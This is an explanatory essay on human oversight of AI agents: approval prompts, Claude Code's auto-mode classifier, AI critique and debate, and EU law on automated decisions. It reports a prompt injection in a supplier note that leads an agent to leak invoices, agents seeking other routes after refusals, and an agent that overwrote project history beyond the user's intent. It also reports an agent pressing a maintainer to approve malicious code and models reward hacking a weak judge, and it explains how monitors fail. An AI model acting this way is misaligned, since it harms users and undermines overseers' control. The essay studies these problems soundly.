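Whether the analysts should defer to the agent depends on the decision. If the agent writes better code than they do, they should usually accept its code and test it. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior also had good reason to sign proposals she hadn't investigated. But choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on what the cooperative wants from the service. The agent can't work that out through greater statistical skill, and the analyst may not know either. The analyst could ask the board,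 or report both results and let the board choose.

Users who defer to an adviser also need some knowledge of what it is trying to achieve, and their impression of the adviser is a poor guide to this. In the financial scenarios that Nonalgorithmic describes, 97.5% of participants with a neutral adviser called it helpful, as did 86.8% and 78.9% of participants with the two kinds of misaligned adviser.

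The harm from deferring to the AI also depends on whether anyone will discover a mistake. Later testing may expose a weak invention that an evaluator accepted, but a good one that the evaluator rejected can go unnoticed. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI most strongly on rejections, so an organisation that wants unusual ideas has more reason to question its evaluators' rejections than their acceptances.

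## Approval prompts from AI agents

The analysts in Anthropic's trial could still change their recommendation after taking the agent's advice. But agents such as Claude Code also run commands, delete files and send data, and some of these actions can't be undone. Many agents therefore show an approval prompt before they act.

Suppose a benefits office asks an agent to fix the program that prints its letters. The agent decides on a step and writes it as a command. The software that runs the agent holds the command back and shows the user a prompt to allow or refuse it. The user can often also tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way after a refusal, so refusing doesn't necessarily end the attempt. If the user can only allow or refuse, the agent has the same advantage as the official in the setter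 model.

### What the prompt shows

Some prompts show the exact command the agent wants to run, and others show the agent's own description of it. The exact command is accurate but may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

A description such as "install the missing parts of the letter program" is easier to understand, but the agent wrote it and may have misread the file or left out the part that matters. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's automatic checker for Claude Code's actions withholds the agent's explanations from the model making the decision, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a wrong decision. A user who relies on the agent's description does not have this protection.

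Even an accurate prompt can hide a problem if it covers only one step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so neither the command nor an accurate description of it would worry the user.

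Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
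| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to have helped a lot. Spelling out the effect may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the data are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. The prompt that spelled out the effect took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account. With that prompt, volunteers still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, though such requests were far more common in the test than they would be at work.

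Most commercial products offer much less help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

### How people answer

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

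The 97% approval rate may be less alarming than it looks, since most commands are safe. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who approves 97% of the 1,000 refuses 30, which could include all 10 dangerous commands or none. To find out, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. A classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action should go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give these four groups:

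| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier. They refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands it allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Having both check every command would have lowered the share that got through from 11.0% to only 10.4%.

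Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after repeated requests. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful to begin with, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

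The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers working on their own projects. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, and people tend to miss rare errors in any kind of checking. The study therefore can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven planted commands or a seventh of people catch nearly all of them. In the second case, an employer could give the risky work to the good reviewers.

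Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. A classifier may be better at catching clearly dangerous commands than actions that are wrong only in context. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. Still, the gap in the study is so large that the classifier probably does better than people who approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic concedes that someone who reviews every action carefully may lose protection by switching to the classifier.

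Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

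Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Among people who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These figures are self-reported, but they give little reason to expect that warning people about the risks would fix the problem.

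People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass at the airport. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The prompts described each action in plain language. The study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, which gave them plenty of reason to stay alert.

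### The classifier becomes the default

Anthropic first offered the classifier as an optional preview called auto mode. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in auto mode on every plan. Unless the user changes the setting, an AI system now decides when to ask a person for approval.

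Many actions don't reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review the edits later. The classifier examines the rest, including most shell commands and web requests. A quick first pass blocks actions when in doubt, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one blocked. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

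When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route, though it sometimes asks the user for permission instead. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also require a prompt for certain actions by setting "ask" rules, which Claude Code applies before it runs the classifier, according to Anthropic's documentation.

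Whether the system returns to manual approval depends on how many actions the classifier blocks, not on how many it gets wrong. If it wrongly allows the agent to delete a database, no block is counted and the user sees no prompt, just as reviewers at the benefits office don't see fraudulent claims outside their queue. A session without prompts may mean that the agent did nothing dangerous, or that it did and the classifier failed to detect it.

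Some of these errors concern a question the user could answer in seconds. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not mean that Claude could overwrite the project's history.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in three products. The study used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one that asked for old files to be deleted but didn't specify whose. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits. The checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so these figures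 can't be used to rank the products.

In 132 of those 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke, so a better model couldn't have looked it up. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and ran the checkers again on the same actions. Claude Code's checker now approved 2 of the 24, compared with 16 when they repeated the test without the sentence. It also blocked far fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

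### Fewer, larger questions

If the agent had asked "Whose files may I delete?" at the start, one answer could have been more useful than a prompt for every deletion. The strongest case for auto mode is that people have limited attention, and they may use it better on a few important decisions than on hundreds of commands.

Answering 200 prompts takes 53 minutes at 16 seconds each, the median for the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. It takes 110 minutes if the prompts spell out the combined effect. A developer could instead spend five minutes on each of ten questions and finish in 50 minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is.

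By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For those users, the classifier adds a check without replacing any careful review.

It is less clear that people will give the attention they save to larger questions, or answer those questions well. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users think about plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Researchers could test whether users spot dangers by planting a harmful step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands. A plan is also the agent's own account of what it intends to do, and the plan may change once the work begins.

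Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They conclude that the developers chose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. The developers set limits for their agents and worked on plans with them before the coding started, so much of their oversight took place before any approval prompt. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

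Yan's experiment gives some evidence on both parts of the argument. A second group saw only ten of the 18 prompts because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. Those ten included all seven actions that participants should have blocked. The group blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% among people who saw all 18 prompts. Yan didn't test that difference statistically, and any benefit of fewer prompts might appear only in a longer session.

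A third group answered broader questions before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, compared with about 60% in the group that reviewed every action. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a question about a whole category can be hard to answer in advance, and people who answer "ask" still get the prompts that the rules were supposed to replace.

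### What the user still knows

If an agent asks less often, the user may also know less when it does ask. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, and so is least prepared when something unusual happens.

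In auto mode, a developer might see no prompts for two hours and then get one because the classifier has blocked twenty actions. The developer has to work out what the agent has been doing, why the classifier kept stopping it and whether the next command is safe. This might be easier for someone who had watched each step, but not for someone who had approved 300 commands without reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train it accordingly. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent can learn to write confident, simplified summaries that discourage checking. This can happen without any intent, just as the model that proposes deductions could learn the highest figure officers would accept. A system that asks for hundreds of approvals a day produces more of this unreliable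 feedback than one that asks for ten, so the problem counts against constant prompts as much as against auto mode.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting agents act freely within set limits and reviewing related actions in batches, rather than having agents ask about everything. They would combine these measures with breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and planted errors that show whether a reviewer is still paying attention. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about whether fewer prompts are enough without such support.

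They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent has them authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from users' own reports and from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing. This evidence makes the concern plausible, but it doesn't show how much worse developers become at catching dangerous commands after a year of supervising agents.

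In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can't intervene effectively unless they also know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Companies often add a confirmation prompt instead, because that is easier than building a usable account of the agent's work. In one example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi co-wrote both critiques, so their agreement isn't independent support.

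A knowledgeable reviewer with the power to refuse can block a harmful change. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent pressed a real software maintainer to approve a malicious change, but the maintainer caught it and refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Some failures involve no dangerous command. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, the result was close enough to pass the researchers' automatic check. There would have been no reason for a user to refuse a request to read the data or calculate an average, or for a classifier that looks for destructive actions to block one. The researchers found the error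 only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little chance to prevent. Auto mode could put users in that position. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a user who no longer sees each command may not know such a change is coming. An organisation can reduce this risk by writing "ask" rules for those changes in advance. Passi and Singh also want the organisation to give someone the time, training and authority to stop the agent.

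## AI critique and debate: narrowing the human's question on purpose

In most of the systems described so far, a person sees only part of the AI's work because reading all of it would take too long. Some AI safety researchers have another reason to limit what the person sees. They expect AI systems to produce work that even a patient expert can't judge as a whole, such as a huge program or a proof with thousands of steps. They work on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One idea is to have an AI system find the point that most needs human judgement and ask the person only about that.

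AI critique and debate deliberately let an AI system choose the question that the reviewer answers. Researchers hope this will be safe if that system is good at exposing mistakes and has an incentive to do so.

### Critique

In critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides whether each objection is right. This helps if checking an objection is easier than finding the flaw. For example, a person might not notice that a summary leaves out a character's death, but can confirm it quickly once they know which page to check.

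OpenAI researchers tested the idea on summaries of short texts. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports that people found about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's critiques. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, and the summaries weren't very hard to check without help.

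A critique helps only with the flaws it mentions, so Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that models could recognise but left out of their critiques. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing between them. In one, they took the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, they had the model criticise both answers and took the one whose flaw a person judged less serious. For summaries, the model's ratings picked better answers, so the ratings contained information that the critiques left out. This gap was about as large in big models as in small ones. On addition and a reading test, the critiques picked better answers.

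The model may have given a low rating because the text's style resembled that of a writer who often makes mistakes, not because it had found a particular mistake and left it out of the critique. But a reviewer who sees only the critiques never sees that rating. Showing it would help, because a low rating with no convincing objection is a reason to look more closely.

Newer AI critics can find more flaws than people do. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review research papers, one system caught 64% of the critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. The systems also raised invalid objections, at rates of at least 3.6% for that system and 16.2% for another. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people made 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as whether it was new, while the AI systems concentrated on technical details. A reviewer who starts from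 the AI's list may therefore overlook questions about the whole paper. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes from a small feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence but also influences which issues human supervisors attend to.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each model for winning, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

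"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller then only has to find out how long an expedited passport takes, rather than compare every destination in the world.

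A similar procedure can find one bad step in a long argument. Suppose a model presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The model states what it has established by step 50, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They divide that half in the same way, and after at most seven divisions the person has only one step to check. An argument with a million steps would take 20 divisions.

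Whether the person sees the mistake depends on the opponent:

| Who chooses the step | Chance that the person sees the mistake |
|---|---|
| The person, at random | 1% |
| An opponent who knows where the mistake is | 100% |
| An opponent who knows there is a mistake but not where | 1% |
| An opponent who believes the whole argument | 0% |

In the last row, both models have the same blind spot. They have nothing to dispute, so nobody asks the person anything.

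The person also has to judge the disputed step correctly. If the opponent can find the mistake in 60 of 100 flawed arguments, and the person then decides correctly 90% of the time, together they catch 54. If the opponent can find only 20, they catch 18, and even perfect judgment by the person would raise that only to 20.

Debates usually use two copies of one model. If one copy deliberately includes a false step, the other can probably recognise it, but if the first makes an honest mistake, the second may well make it too. Debate between copies should protect better against deception than against honest mistakes. It can still catch some of them, because checking is often easier than solving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that models that could solve 60–74% of a set of problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76–91% of the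 time.

A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to problems whose solutions come with a short proof, a class called NP. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, a debate between perfect debaters would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In their only experiment, a much more modest test with software as the judge, two agents argued about which digit was in a picture by revealing one pixel at a time. When the judge saw only six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

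### Debates in front of people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

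The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people could question a single model that argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is good evidence that an opponent helps, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so some of its gain could have come from people dropping a false belief and guessing. An accuracy of 57.6% is also far too low for important decisions.

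When the researchers regrouped several people's answers and counted them as votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of the judgements reached that level of confidence.

Debate was less dependable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

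A debater can also win on style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. When they made one side's presentation more persuasive, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. They had kept only debates in which the change swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters also choose which true claims the judge sees. Debaters therefore have influence even when the verdict is correct.

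Both of these experiments tested whether people can tell which side has the better case, which is harder than checking how long it takes to get a passport. Neither experiment had debates that came down to a single fact the judge could look up. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a more demanding goal for debate, in which people rely on an answer only once they fully understand why it is correct.

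### Mistakes that nobody can find

An opponent can know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake, as in the third row of the table. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020 after it came up in debate experiments, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which uses prime numbers to explain it.

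A quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but finding its factors can take more computing power than either debater has. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones. The small range that a person eventually checks almost certainly won't contain a factor.

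The judge can't solve this by believing the opponent, because a dishonest opponent can also claim that a sound argument must have a mistake somewhere. No long argument can win if the judge always accepts that objection, but if the judge never accepts it, a debater can get away with a false claim by making the argument complicated enough.

An earlier reply, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), sets up debate so that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing, even if its opponent has vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part works.

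Prover-estimator debate avoids this because the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The models repeat the process with that claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the error, and gains more if the error is larger.

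In a simplified, single-round version with the 100-step argument, the estimator can tell that one step is wrong but not which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If the prover can't locate the mistake either, it can pick any step and claim that 99% is too low. It will gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing from its false argument.

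But the same tactic works against a correct argument. If all 100 steps are right, the estimator can still reject the conclusion by doubting each step slightly. The prover then gains only 0.01 from the step it picks, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. They measure this effect with a number, ρ (rho), which is 100 in the 100-step argument because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion 100% likely to fail. Their example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study changes the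 probability of the conclusion by at most four percentage points. The protocol saves a lot of work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims.

They also assume that an honest prover can correctly answer every question its argument breaks down into. If either assumption fails, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument. An honest estimator can still win on average against a false one, using computing effort comparable to the prover's. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it could make the method useless for conclusions that depend on a long chain of exact steps.

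This is a mathematical result, not an experiment, and it assumes the person's final judgement is correct. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so the prover must present only a few at a time. The July 2026 version of the paper uses a new definition of stability to fix an error in an earlier version's main theorem. The mistake still gets through if the estimator is as confident as the prover in all 100 steps.

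### Judges who already know the AI's answer

A judge may also favour one side before the debate starts. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. If reviewers know that a system is usually right, automation bias can lead them to believe its answer, and confirmation bias can then keep them from changing their minds. In *Confirmation Bias*, a paper from the AAAI conference on AI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions written by the AI would help people check its answers.

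The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and knew that it was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also got six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

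The research questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so people who spent hours on research did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. A participant could diligently research the questions that were unlikely to help, find that everything agreed with the AI, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

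Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They suspect that people achieved this partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. Suppose a person faces 100 questions with two options each, knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, getting about 70 right. A model gets 75% right both on the 40 questions the person knows and on the other 60. If the person defers to the model only on the 60, the pair gets 85 right (40 + 45), more than either alone. But the person catches the model's errors only on questions they could already answer, so the result is little evidence of whether people can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

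In a pilot with 192 people, the researchers showed some participants one AI-written argument for each option. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. The researchers didn't test debates in which the two sides answer each other, so the experiment doesn't show that debate fails.

### When a narrower question helps

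GPT-4 wrote the research questions about its own answers, and nothing rewarded it for proving itself wrong. An opponent with the opposite incentive should ask more useful questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this incentive at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When they also trained a critic to argue against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

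But opposed incentives can also go wrong if the judge can't reject false objections, because the critic gains from every objection that succeeds. In early runs, the critic's objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which could also keep a critic from explaining a complicated mistake.

The opponent also has to be able to find the mistake. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, with the weaker model as the judge. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher at telling right answers from wrong ones when it heard from a critic as well as the model that had written the answer. The critic in those pairs was better at the task than the judge was alone. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and debate didn't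 help. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so one good objection may help the judge more than a long debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

Using another model doesn't guarantee an independent check. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, all the models flagged the same 9.43 paragraphs per paper on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 0.73 that no other model did. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a report on an AI system for open mathematical problems, describes an incorrect proof that the system's critic accepted. GPT-5.5 Pro then flagged the right part of the proof but recommended only minor revisions until it was given a human solution. On another problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic without that history rejected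 them all. So a critic without the earlier history can help even when it uses the same model.

Finally, the judge has to be able to settle the question, and has to do the work of settling it. In one of Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it summarised the objection instead of testing it, and did its own checking for only 16–31%.

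Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute in which one model writes a large change to a program and another claims that one function returns the wrong value. The models trace their disagreement to a software library, and then to which version of it the live system runs. A person could settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

A benefits office could use an opposing model in a similar way. If one model recommends stopping a payment because of an unexplained £900 deposit, a second model could be rewarded for finding evidence that the deposit is a loan from the claimant's sister. The officer would then only have to check the name on the transfer and phone the sister. The second model would need the full bank records, not the first model's summary, and access to claims outside the queue. Otherwise nobody would dispute the system's decisions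 on the other 9,500 claims.

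## What the law counts as a human decision

The benefits office counts 500 human decisions because an officer signed each one. Claimants have extra rights when a machine decides about them, so it matters to them whether the law also treats these decisions as human. In the European Union, these rights come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as the automatic refusal of a loan.

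An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in. But if an officer's signature makes the decision no longer "solely" automated, the organisation doesn't have to meet any of these conditions.

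### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder to avoid Article 22 in this way. The judgment is better known as *SCHUFA*, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the score's inputs and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

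Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based on automated processing and seriously affects the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and software had clearly produced the score. On the question of effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that when a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself an automated decision, even though the bank holds what the economists call formal authority to grant or refuse the loan.

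The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) found that the other conditions were more clearly met than the requirement that a score be a "decision", and noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks use scores. The Court set no percentage threshold for relying "strongly" on a score, so a lender that often overrules low scores might get a different result.

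### Queues, forms and prompts

In SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can be a decision when another organisation relies on it heavily. Applying the judgment to the benefits office, which uses its own model, is an inference. The Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on how many organisations are involved, but its concern about missing explanations is weaker here because the office has both the score and the claimant's file.

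In the earlier triage queue example, officers found fraud in 150 of the 500 claims they reviewed. A high score therefore led to a stopped payment 30% of the time, far from "almost all cases", so the officers probably made those decisions themselves. But if the system suspends a payment as soon as it flags a claim, the claimant loses money before anyone looks at the file, and the flag could count as an automated decision.

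Nobody looks at the other 9,500 claims. Article 22 isn't expressly limited to unfavourable decisions, so it may also cover paying these claims automatically. If it does, a claimant whom the system underpaid could ask for a person to look at the claim. This wouldn't help the office find missed fraud, because a fraudster has no reason to contest a payment. In hiring, the system rejects the people it never shows to a recruiter, so they have much more reason to use these rights.

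A pre-filled form may be closer to SCHUFA. Suppose the system drafts a decision to stop payment on 500 claims, and officers sign 480 of the drafts (96%). The Court asked how strongly the bank relied on the score, not whether it was right to do so, so evidence that the drafts were good may not help the office. But an officer who phones the landlord before signing has done more than rely on the draft, even if they agree with it. The 96% is therefore a reason to look at how officers work, but shouldn't settle the matter alone.

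Most approval prompts probably fall outside Article 22, because they ask about actions that aren't decisions about a person, such as fixing a program that prints letters. But an agent might ask permission to run a command that stops 300 people's benefits. If the user clicks "allow" without seeing any of their files, it would be hard to call the result 300 human decisions. SCHUFA doesn't settle that case either.

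### What the AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act instead requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, whoever makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

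The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that all this is possible. It must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that assigns oversight to an officer who can't restore a payment would have trouble meeting that requirement.

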